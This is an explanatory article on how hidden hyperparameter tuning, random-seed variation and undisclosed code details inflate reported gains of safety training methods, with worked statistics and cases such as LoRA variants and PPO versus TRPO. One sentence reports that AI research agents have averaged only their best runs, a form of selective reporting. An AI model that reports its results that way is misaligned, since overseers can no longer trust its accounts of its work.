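# Hidden tuning effort and inflated results in evaluations of safety training methods

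## What a comparison of training methods measures

Hidden tuning effort is work that helped a training method score well in a published result but that readers cannot see. Researchers may have tried and dropped settings, discarded runs, adjusted the code until the method worked, or given their own method more attention than the older one they compared it with. The problem applies to machine learning in general, but it is particularly relevant to AI safety. Safety researchers regularly propose new ways of training a language model to refuse dangerous requests, behave as its developers intend, or lose hazardous knowledge, and they usually support the proposal by showing that the new method outscores older ones. A developer who uses such a comparison to choose a safeguard needs to know how much of the gap comes from the method itself.

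### Runs, settings and scores

A training method is a general procedure for changing a model's behaviour, and a training run is one application of it. During a run, a program feeds the model data in batches and, after each batch, shifts the model's numerical weights slightly in the direction that improves some objective. Before the run starts, the researcher has to set the hyperparameters, which are quantities that the run will not learn from data. The one that comes up most often is the learning rate, which sets the size of each shift. Training becomes unstable if the learning rate is too large, and the model hardly changes if it is too small.

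A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameters, code details and evaluation settings. The definition includes evaluation settings because they can affect results more than everything else in the configuration. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that changing how the evaluator formats the prompt can reduce a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

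Chance also affects a run's score. The random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data, so running the same configuration with two different seeds usually gives two different scores. The baseline is the older or simpler method that researchers compare a new one against.

Researchers who want an unbiased score keep three datasets separate. They train the weights on the training set, choose between configurations on the validation (or development) set, and measure the chosen configuration once on the test set. If they use a test score to make a choice, the test set becomes a second validation set. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), which compares methods that adapt a model by training only a small number of weights, illustrates this separation. The team chose learning rates from a grid of five, using only development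 accuracy. For one method on one model, the largest rate on the grid won at all three adapter sizes, which suggests that the grid did not go high enough. The team then tried two larger rates, and one of these won on the development data at two of the three sizes. Because they had already seen the test results, they reported the extension separately and left the main comparison unchanged.

### The methods that safety researchers compare

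In reinforcement learning with a policy-gradient method, the model writes answers to prompts, and a scoring program, often a second model trained on human judgements, rates each one. The update to the weights $\theta$ is proportional to $\Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The gradient gives the direction that makes answer $a$ to prompt $s$ more likely, and $\Psi$ measures how good the answer was, so good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used version, also limits how much a single round of updates can gain by changing an answer's probability, and the width of that limit is another hyperparameter.

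Preference optimisation trains directly on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO came out in May 2023, and Lambert recalls a delay before people found the data and the surprisingly low learning rates that made it work. Anyone who tested it in those months at more usual rates could have reported in good faith that it was weak. DPO now has many variants, and *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 of them over five seeds.

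Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. According to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the model should no longer show the knowledge or behaviour found in a chosen body of text, and its performance on unrelated tasks should not change. An unlearning experiment therefore produces at least two scores, and a setting that improves the first can ruin the second. Much the same is true of safety training in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends measuring its effects on safety, fit to preferences and usefulness together.

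### What a score belongs to

A paper's claim is usually about a method, such as "X is safer than DPO." Its evidence is a number that depends on the method, its configuration, and the search that found the configuration. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which sets out a standard competition for such algorithms, describes most of them as templates that cannot be run until their hyperparameters have values. A comparison therefore has to fix either the values or a procedure for finding them, and that procedure, including the range of values it may search, is part of what is being compared.

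One of its experiments changed only the search range for the settings of AdamW, a common rule for turning gradients into weight changes. The experimenters defined a broad range and a narrow one that lay wholly inside it, both of which looked reasonable beforehand. They drew 100 settings from each range and trained with all of them. To imitate a researcher who can run only 20 trials, they then repeatedly drew 20 of the 100 results and kept the one with the best validation score. The narrow range gave better results on every task in the benchmark. Its median error was 23.3% on one standard image classifier, against 24.3% for the broad range, and 22.0% against 23.6% on another. The broad range did worse because many of its 20 trials used poor settings. With unlimited trials it could not have lost, since it contains every setting in the narrow range. A researcher who gives a baseline the broad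 range, and a new method a range already narrowed by experience, weakens the baseline without noticing.

The largest measurement of how much scores depend on configuration and how much on chance comes from Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026). In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, they studied systems that learn to act from recorded data, on tasks such as simulated robotics and Atari games. They trained ten algorithms on up to 114 datasets, with around 200 configurations for most pairings of algorithm and dataset. In 92% of the pairings, scores varied more between configurations than between random seeds (83% after removing outlying configurations). Tuning also changed how the algorithms ranked. On 49 shared datasets, an algorithm called IQL overtook one called BCQ when tuned settings replaced the ones their inventors had recommended or used.

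Repeating seeds and widening the search therefore address different problems. Running ten seeds shows how much one configuration's score varies, but not whether the baseline's configuration was a bad one. Among the best quarter of configurations, however, the choice of setting mattered about as much as the seed, so chance is again a plausible explanation for a difference between two well-tuned methods. These results come from small control systems, not language models, so the percentages may not carry over to safety training.

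### Fifty configurations against one

In a hypothetical case, a team devises a new way to train a model to refuse harmful requests. Over several months, it tries the method in 50 configurations and keeps the best one. It runs the baseline only once, using the default settings of a public code library. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, the new method gets 84 and the baseline gets 78, and the team reports an improvement of six points.

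Write $\mu(N,c)$ for the average score the new method $N$ would reach in configuration $c$ over many seeds, and $N^*$ for the highest such average in any configuration. Define $\mu(B,c)$ and $B^*$ in the same way for the baseline. The team reports the new method in its chosen configuration $\hat c$ and the baseline at its defaults $d$, each from a single run with some luck, $\varepsilon$, in it. The gap then splits exactly into four parts:

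$$\text{gap} = (N^* - B^*) + (B^* - \mu(B,d)) - (N^* - \mu(N,\hat c)) + (\varepsilon_N - \varepsilon_B)$$

Only $N^* - B^*$ compares the methods at their best. The next bracket is what the baseline lost by running at its defaults. *Tunability* (2018) names this quantity and defines it as the difference in expected error between a reference configuration, such as the software's defaults, and the best configuration for that dataset. The bracket with the minus sign is the performance that the team's own search failed to find. The last bracket is luck, which tends to inflate the result because the team kept the highest of 50 noisy scores, and high scores are more often lucky than unlucky. This is the source of selection bias.

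Suppose the new method would average 83 at its best settings and the baseline would average 82. The baseline is run at its default settings, where it averages 78, and it scores 78. The new method's chosen configuration averages 82.5, but the reported run scores 84. The six-point gap is the 1-point difference between the methods at their best, plus 4 points from leaving the baseline untuned, plus 1.5 points from a lucky run, minus 0.5 points because the chosen configuration falls short of the new method's best. Readers who see only 84 and 78 can't tell this case from one in which the new method is six points better.

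The formula leaves out some explanations for the new method's advantage. The new method may run in the team's own code, with some small improvement that the library lacks. The team may have picked the best of the 50 by test score. It may also have chosen the benchmark, or the way of counting refusals, after seeing which choice favoured the method, a problem statisticians call forking paths.

Comparing the methods at their best settings is also only one way to read the claim. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) argues that a method should be judged partly on how easy it is to find good settings for it, and that a table of best scores doesn't show how the method would have done with a smaller search. A developer with money for one run wants to know how the two methods compare at their defaults. In the invented case, the team has reported only the new method's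 best result, so comparing 50 trials against one doesn't show how the methods compare either at their best or at their defaults. Even 50 trials for each method might not establish which is better. Omi and colleagues found that on continuous-control tasks, 25 to 50 trials brought most of the available improvement in score, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle.

Something close to the invented case has happened in research on LoRA, a technique that trains small matrices added to a model's weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. Many papers have proposed improved versions. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 of these papers and found that 46 presented their results at a fixed learning rate. They then searched widely for good settings for plain LoRA and nine of the improved versions, on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters.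 With suitable learning rates, the best results of all ten methods were within 1–2% of one another. In one setting on the smallest model, the methods were within 0.84 percentage points of one another, yet the best learning rate for a variant called PiSSA differed from plain LoRA's by a factor of ten. The original PiSSA work had reported a gain of around 10% on a test of school mathematics. When methods share a single learning rate, the winner is apt to be whichever one that rate suits. The study covered mathematics, coding, common sense and following instructions, so it shows that this mechanism can produce most of a published gain but is not direct evidence about safety training.

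Some researchers now anticipate the objection that their baselines were poorly tuned. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing practice problems for reasoning models, reports retraining two of its baselines at six learning rates. Neither rose above about 35% accuracy, well below the new method, and the rate used in the main comparison was already the best or level with the best. This rules out the learning rate as the explanation for the gap, at least on the one dataset and one seed tested, but it doesn't rule out the baselines' other settings, which were held fixed.

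### What counts as hidden tuning effort

Tuning effort is everything that researchers spend on making a method work: the tuning budget (the configurations or computing time used to search for settings), their own hours, and the versions they abandoned. It is hidden when it influenced a reported result and readers cannot see it. This excludes a failed project that had no effect on the published number and a huge search that the paper discloses. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, reports on AI systems that proposed 1,601 safety-training methods, and a reader who knows that count can allow for it. A paper that gives its final learning rate but omits the thirty it rejected has hidden tuning effort, even if its table of settings looks complete. Lee and colleagues found that even among the LoRA papers that did tune, many reported only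 the final best performance and left unclear whether the search ranges were adequate.

Tuning is a normal and necessary part of developing a training method. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe for this stage of training can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs, and reports that the team behind Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, ran something like thousands of small-scale experiments and evaluations before it had its final model. A comparison becomes misleading when one method has had this tuning, the other has not, and the difference isn't disclosed in the paper. If both methods were tuned equally, the gap between their scores would be more trustworthy, though both scores could still be too high.

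Hidden tuning effort also differs from fraud, in which somebody makes up or alters the numbers. In the hypothetical example, every number is real, the team could produce the log of the winning run, and it may sincerely believe its six-point result.

Leakage of test data into training is a separate fault. Lambert describes how test questions posted on the web end up in training data, and how the Tülu 3 team found overlaps between popular open datasets and popular benchmarks. Leakage inflates a score even if the researchers trained only once and tuned nothing, and researchers can fix it by searching the training data for test questions and removing them. Choosing a configuration by its test score is a borderline case, because information about the test reaches the final model through the researcher's choice even though no test questions enter the training data. When the paper does not disclose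 that choice, it counts as hidden tuning effort.

Even if two teams tune their methods fairly, they learn little about which one makes a model safer if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. A benchmark has construct validity if it represents what matters about the phenomenon it is supposed to capture. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 experts and found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined and scored things like "safety". *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents and found that on one of them, R-Judge, a rule that always answers "unsafe" outscored five of the AI systems tested.

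Leech and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, place these faults in a wider taxonomy of practices that can inflate a result without being outright fraud. Its categories are contamination, cherry-picking and misreporting. Leakage is a form of contamination, and most hidden tuning effort is cherry-picking, whether of seeds, settings or a weak baseline. Such cherry-picking becomes misreporting when the paper describes the chosen result as though it had been the only attempt. Leech and colleagues caution that their list covers practices that could inflate results, and that they do not estimate how often researchers engage in them.

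## Random seeds and run-to-run variation

In the hypothetical comparison of 84 with 78, luck supplied 1.5 of the six points. Researchers can't tell how much of a gap is luck from a single pair of scores, so they have to repeat the training or the testing to measure it. Training the model again shows how much the method's results vary, while retesting the same model shows only how noisy the test is.

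### Where the randomness comes from

The training program draws a new network's initial weights at random. Safety training usually starts from an existing model, but a technique such as LoRA adds matrices with random starting values. The program also shuffles the data, so two runs go through the same examples in a different order. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data by trying answers or moves, and a lucky early attempt changes what it tries later.

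The random seed is meant to fix all of these choices, but runs with the same seed can still differ because of the hardware. Graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from run to run. Rounding makes the sum depend slightly on that order, and the differences can grow over thousands of updates. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how far they grow in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took a language model with one billion parameters and repeated its pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, twice more from the same seed. They then gave every version the same safety training and compared which harmful prompts each one failed to refuse. The correlation was 0.985 between models built on the same pretraining run. It was 0.814 between models from different seeds and 0.844 between reruns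 of one seed, so reusing the seed barely improved agreement.

Luck can still affect a comparison even when fixing the seed makes runs exactly repeatable. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that a method might not do as well under other seeds, and that the chosen seeds may favour one method. Changing the seed can also have no effect when it should have one. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, 12 of the 20 DPO variants each had the same final loss under all five seeds because of how the code sampled its data.

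Evaluation also adds randomness. A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely word. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models 20 times each, using four temperatures and five seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts (refused, partly answered or answered) across the 20 attempts. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely word, the verdict still changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to GPU arithmetic and to inconsistency in the model that judged the answers.

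### Retraining a model and retesting it

Standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from their average. Let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation between training runs of one configuration, and $\sigma_E$ the standard deviation between repeated tests of one trained model. If a team trains $n$ models and tests each of them $m$ times, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_T^2 + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{m}\right).$$

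Extra testing raises $m$, which shrinks only the second term. A team that trains one model and tests it a thousand times gets a precise score for that model but cannot tell what a second training run would have scored.

Retesting also reuses the same questions, so it doesn't show how the model would handle others of the same kind. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that a score near 50% on 36 questions has a 95% margin of about 16 points either way. With 500 questions, the margin is 4.4 points.

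Some teams have measured variation from both training and testing, and found that training variation was larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one training recipe with new seeds and tested every model at temperature 0. The variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote. In robotics, *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports scores of 0.32, 0.47 and 0.51 for three seeds of one configuration. The standard deviation across these seeds is about three times the standard deviation from rescoring, and the full range is more than five times as large, so retesting noise can't account for the differences.

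Repeating only the safety training misses the variation that comes from pretraining. Chang and colleagues built 150 models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two safety-training seeds per run. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, all with wide margins of error. If a study compares two safety methods on the same pretrained model, that model's peculiarities affect both and may largely cancel out. The result then holds for that model, but another pretraining run on the same data could give a different result.

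### Five runs against five

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn games or robot control by trial and error, encountered this problem before language-model researchers did. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, to train ten controllers for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed between runs. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, as a paper comparing two methods would. The average curves differed so much that a t-test over the course of training gave $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups don't really differ, as was the case here. If the groups had been labeled as different methods, a researcher could have published one as an improvement on the other.

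Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one division shows that such a gap can arise but not how often. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated the frequency. They took 42 runs of one configuration, repeatedly drew two groups at random, and tested each pair for a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, gave a false alarm slightly more often than the intended 5% of the time. Another common test, based on bootstrap intervals, did so about 10% of the time. A suitable test therefore keeps false alarms fairly rare even with five seeds per group. A reader who only compares averages has no such protection and will see one group as better every time, even though both come from the same configuration.

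Henderson and colleagues also found published work in which researchers averaged only their best few runs. AI research agents have since taken the same shortcut.

Agarwal and colleagues examined how small numbers of runs affect a field's rankings, using Atari 100k as a case study. In this benchmark, an algorithm gets only two to three hours of play to learn each of 26 video games. Most papers had used three or five runs per game and reported the median score across games. The team trained five published algorithms 100 times each on every game. They then imitated typical papers by repeatedly drawing small sets of runs from the 100 and recalculating the median.

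The medians moved enough to cast doubt on published rankings. For instance, the algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although the published scores ranked OTR higher. The team needed 50 to 100 runs to estimate the median reliably, far more than most projects could run. Small samples also biased the median. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from the 100-run figure by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a rival.

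Because few groups can do 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues proposed ways to draw more reliable conclusions from a few. The first is to report an interval instead of a single number, using a stratified bootstrap. For each game, a program draws a new set of runs from that game's existing runs, allowing repeats, and then recalculates the overall score across games. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. On Atari 100k, ten runs per game gave reliable intervals, while three gave intervals that were too narrow.

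They also proposed replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all games and runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and ten runs each, this averages the middle 130 of 260 scores. One game with an enormous score cannot dominate the result, as it can with an ordinary mean, and the interval is much narrower than the median's. When the team applied these tools to other benchmarks, many claimed advances looked doubtful. On a set of simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had reportedly beaten.

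The interquartile mean is less suitable as the only summary of a safety result because it discards the worst quarter of the scores. If a training method fails badly in one run out of ten, a developer needs to know about that run. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which keeps such failures visible.

### Noise in language-model scores

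By 2025, researchers were using reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics, and often judged the gains on very small tests. AIME'24, a set of competition problems, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine trained models 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed. They reported a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds. In their later ten-seed results, with settings tuned for each model, most standard deviations on AIME'24 were between about 3 and 7 points, still large compared with the gains papers were reporting. Running the same model on a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds.

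Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one standard procedure. Three of these, the Open-RS models, were trained from a small model, R1-Distill 1.5B, and their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. On AIME'24, over ten evaluation seeds, the starting model averaged 28.7 and the Open-RS models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7. The team found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR, another model trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, averaged 37.0. Based on the published standard deviations, the 95% interval for its 8.3-point lead over the starting model is roughly 3 to 14 points. On the following year's problems, DeepScaleR averaged 30.3 and the starting model 22.3.

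These were repeated tests of single trained models. They give good evidence that the released DeepScaleR model is better at these problems than the model it started from. They don't show whether repeating the training would produce as large a gain, because that depends on $\sigma_T$, which can't be measured by varying evaluation seeds.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) retrained models with different seeds and measured their safety. Earlier work had shown that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Fraser and colleagues trained two small models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets. They repeated each combination with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests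 that a model fulfilled, as judged by another model.

The experiment measured variation from sampling and from training seeds separately. Testing one model five times at temperature 0.7 gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider for models with the extra training than for the originals. Retraining with a new seed changed the scores even at temperature 0. In the most extreme case, the 1-billion-parameter model scored from 0.73 to 0.82 after four passes through the same data, depending on the seed. A nine-point drop in harmfulness from a single run of a safety method would be no larger than this difference between seeds.

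Training on the ordinary datasets substantially raised harmfulness in all four combinations of model and data, although the exact scores varied with the seed. Higher temperature also made the smaller model more harmful on average, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who trained only one model could have concluded the opposite.

### How many seeds a three-point gain needs

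Suppose a team trains models with two methods, using five seeds for each, and the scores of both methods have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far the observed gap typically lies from the true one, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{5^2}{5} + \frac{5^2}{5}} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}.$$

For a 95% interval, the team multiplies this by 2.31, which gives a margin of about 7.3 points either way. The usual multiplier of 1.96 would be too small because the team estimates the standard deviation from only ten runs. If the new method comes out 3 points ahead, the interval runs from −4.3 to 10.3, so the data are consistent with a useful gain, no gain, or a loss.

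If the true gain is 3 points, the experiment has only about a 13% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. An observed gap has to reach roughly 7.3 points to be significant, which is more than twice the true gain. If researchers publish only the significant results, the published gains will therefore be too large, even if everyone tuned fairly and nobody picked a favourable seed.

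To plan a better experiment, the team can use the standard formula for the number of seeds per method:

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 25 \times 7.84}{9} \approx 44.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the gain the team wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists. The team therefore needs 44 seeds per method, or 88 training runs. About 23 per method would narrow the margin to 3 points, but a true 3-point gain would then fall short of significance about half the time. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of seeds. With the same formula and standard deviation, Verma gets 16 seeds for a 5-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain.

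A standard deviation of 5 is high for current language-model training, but it does occur. *MAPES* (2026) compares alignment methods over three training seeds and reports standard deviations mostly below 1 point, with a few close to 3. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents try to improve a 4-billion-parameter model, most standard deviations are between 1 and 3 points, but one is 5.6 in mathematics and another is 6.9 in coding. With a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives only seven seeds per method to detect a 3-point gain. The right number of seeds therefore depends on the model and the test, so a team has to measure the variation before choosing.

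Estimating the standard deviation between runs also takes many runs. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation calculated from three seeds extends from half the calculated value to six times that value. Many small standard deviations together, as in *MAPES*, are therefore better evidence that variation is low than a single one. Colas and colleagues warn that small pilot studies underestimate the standard deviation on average. In one of their examples, a pilot of five runs that happened to underestimate it by 40% would lead a team to plan seven runs per method when it needed 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, but many teams could not do more than that in the whole experiment.

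### When there is money for only a few runs

Nobody can pretrain a large model 88 times. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Safety training usually comes after pretraining and can cost far less. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues paid between $17 and $38 to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini once, so five repeats would have cost less than $200. Reinforcement learning on large models costs much more, but *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) still reports results from three seeds of each main setting on a 32-billion-parameter model. The standard deviations were at most about half a point, compared with 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model. Three seeds can be enough when the variation is that small and the gain is several points. When training is expensive, variation is high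 and the claimed gain is small, researchers cannot establish the gain by repetition alone.

Researchers can sometimes learn more from each run by pairing runs that use the same seed. If the same random variation affects two methods' scores, subtracting one score from the other within each seed removes it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to describe its own internal states in words. Each DPO run followed an earlier stage of training with the same seed, and the paper measured DPO's gain within each of five seeds. The average gain on one measure was 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between seeds. Five seeds were ample for that comparison, since the 95% margin was only about 0.012.

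Pairing works only if the paired scores rise and fall together, and giving two methods the same seed number doesn't ensure that. When pretraining runs shared only their initial weights, or only their data order, Chang and colleagues detected no increase in agreement about which harmful prompts the models refused.

A team can also reduce the noise. Verma reports that training with weights stored at 4-bit precision had about a third of the standard deviation of training at the usual precision, which cut the required seeds from 56 to six or seven. However, the result then applies to low-precision training, which a developer may not plan to use. Sampling more answers to each question doesn't require changing the method, but it reduces only $\sigma_E$.

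A team that runs each method only once can't estimate run-to-run variation from its own results and has to use an estimate from similar experiments. If that estimate is a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two methods is about 14 points. If it is 1 point, the margin is about 3. A 30-point gain exceeds both margins, so one run per method is enough to support it, but a 2-point gain is within the margin in both cases.

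A single training run provides much more evidence about the model it produced than about the training method. A developer deciding whether to release that model needs to know how it behaves, and repeated testing is the right way to find out. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), which proposes rescaling selected weights to make models refuse more often, takes most of its safety rates from one round of generated answers per configuration. The researchers then repeated one attack test five times on six models. The standard deviations were at most 4.8 points, far smaller than the gains. This is good evidence that the altered models resist that attack better than the originals did. Researchers need to train more than one model before claiming that a training method reliably produces safer models.

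Researchers also have to decide how to divide their runs among models. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh single runs on five different models against five runs on one model. The repeated runs show how much results on that model vary by chance. Single runs on five models mix this variation with differences between the models, but they test a broader claim. Chance alone would make the new method beat the baseline on all five only once in 32 attempts, provided that the team chose the five models beforehand and reports all of them.

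## Code details that produce the gain credited to the algorithm

Repeated runs can show that one program trains better models than another, but not which part of the program is responsible. A paper usually presents a training method's central idea in a page or two, while the code contains dozens of further choices. Those that the paper leaves out or treats as minor are implementation details. If the new method's code has helpful details that the baseline's code lacks, the performance gap will persist however many seeds are run, and readers will credit it to the central idea. Researchers have examined this problem most closely in PPO's reported advantage over its predecessor, TRPO.

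### What TRPO and PPO each contribute

In a policy-gradient method, the experience that the current model collects is a poor guide to how a very different model would perform, so a large update can ruin performance. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) and PPO both try to keep updates small. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the updated model gives an action, divided by the probability that the old model gave it. Let $A$ be the action's advantage, which measures how much better it turned out than expected. TRPO solves

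$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[\rho A]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \delta.$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's action probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\delta$ is the limit. Enforcing the limit takes expensive calculations. PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective instead:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\big].$$

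The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing once a good action is 20% more likely than before. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers widely credited this clipping for PPO's higher scores.

### Nine additions in PPO's code

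Engstrom and colleagues compared OpenAI's standard PPO code with the PPO paper and found nine additions that the paper barely described or did not mention. The TRPO baselines lacked them. They fully tested four:

- Value clipping limits how much one update can change the value network, a second network that predicts future reward and helps to calculate the advantage.
- Reward scaling divides each reward by a running standard deviation.
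- Orthogonal initialisation draws the starting weights in a particular way and scales them differently in each layer.
- Learning-rate annealing lowers the learning rate as training goes on.

The other five cut off extreme rewards, rescale observations, cut off extreme observations, use tanh as the activation function and cap the overall size of the gradient.

The team trained PPO with all 16 on/off combinations of four additions on two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Humanoid. They used five seeds and a range of learning rates, and kept the best learning rate for each combination. PPO reached its highest rewards only with reward scaling, the special initialisation and annealing switched on. Testing every combination of all nine additions would have meant 512 combinations, which was too many for the team to run.

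### Separating the algorithm from the additions

To measure how much the additions contributed to PPO's lead, Engstrom and colleagues also built the two versions missing from the original comparison: PPO-M (for "minimal"), which has the clipping but not the additions, and TRPO+, which is TRPO with the additions. A fifth version has the additions but no clipping. The team trained at least 80 agents for each average reward below, so the large gaps are unlikely to be due to lucky seeds.

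| Version | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | no | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO-M | no | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO+ | yes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO | yes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping | yes | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

A conventional comparison sets PPO with the code additions against TRPO without them, and PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. The share of each lead that comes from the additions depends on whether they are made before or after the switch from TRPO to PPO. On Walker2d, making the additions first raises the score by 259 points, and switching to PPO then adds 242. Switching first lowers the score by 56 points, and the additions then raise it by 557. Averaged over the two orders, the additions account for 408 of the 501 points, or 81%. The same calculation gives 84% on Hopper. On Humanoid, the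 additions account for more than the whole lead, because switching from TRPO to PPO lowers the score by 68 points on average.

The results support the paper's conclusion that the additions mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, but they don't show that the choice had no effect. Without the additions, PPO-M beat TRPO on Humanoid by 88 points, about 15%, and the 95% intervals were well apart. With the additions, PPO beat TRPO+ on Walker2d and lost to it on Humanoid, again by clear margins.

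Some of these comparisons also involve unequal tuning. The team took PPO's additions unchanged from OpenAI's code. It searched over combinations of additions for TRPO+ and the version without clipping, according to an appendix to the paper. The team also gave TRPO+ a new addition, a schedule that changes the limit $\delta$ during training. Part of TRPO+'s 224-point lead on Humanoid may therefore come from the extra search. The comparison of PPO-M with TRPO avoids this problem because neither had any additions to tune.

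The version without clipping scored higher than PPO-M on all three tasks, and Engstrom and colleagues conclude that clipping is often no more important than the additions. On Walker2d, however, that version scored 425 points below full PPO despite the wider search, so clipping may have helped there.

The team also found that clipping does not reliably keep ratios within the set range. At the start of each update, the new and old models are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does not affect the first step. Clipping takes effect only after a ratio has left the range, and a single large step can carry it far outside. In the experiments, PPO's largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit. With the additions, the divergence between successive models peaked halfway through training and then fell, whereas in PPO-M it kept rising. The additions therefore helped limit how far the model moved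 in each update, an effect that researchers had credited to clipping.

### Larger tests and other codebases

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, extended this kind of test to more than 50 choices. They implemented them all in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Varying one choice at a time can mislead when choices interact, so they grouped related choices, included the learning rate in every group, and sampled random combinations within each. They measured how well each option did among its best 5% of configurations, roughly what a researcher would get by trying 20 configurations and keeping the best.

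Making the initial weights in the last layer of the action network much smaller had one of the largest effects, raising performance on Humanoid by 66%, yet papers rarely mention this choice. Rescaling observations was crucial on four of the five robots. PPO's clipped objective beat the other objectives on four robots and was among the best on the fifth. This doesn't contradict Engstrom and colleagues, because the alternatives included the plain policy gradient and several newer objectives, but not TRPO.

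The two studies disagree about some details. Engstrom and colleagues found annealing important, while Andrychowicz and colleagues measured very small gains from it, except for a 15% gain on one robot. They also found that value clipping, one of the nine additions in the standard code, lowered performance. In their tests, rescaling the value network's targets greatly improved performance on two robots but lowered it on Walker2d, where Engstrom and colleagues had seen a benefit from a similar step. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because they had switched value clipping off. If so, each study measured the effect of rescaling only in combination with its other settings.

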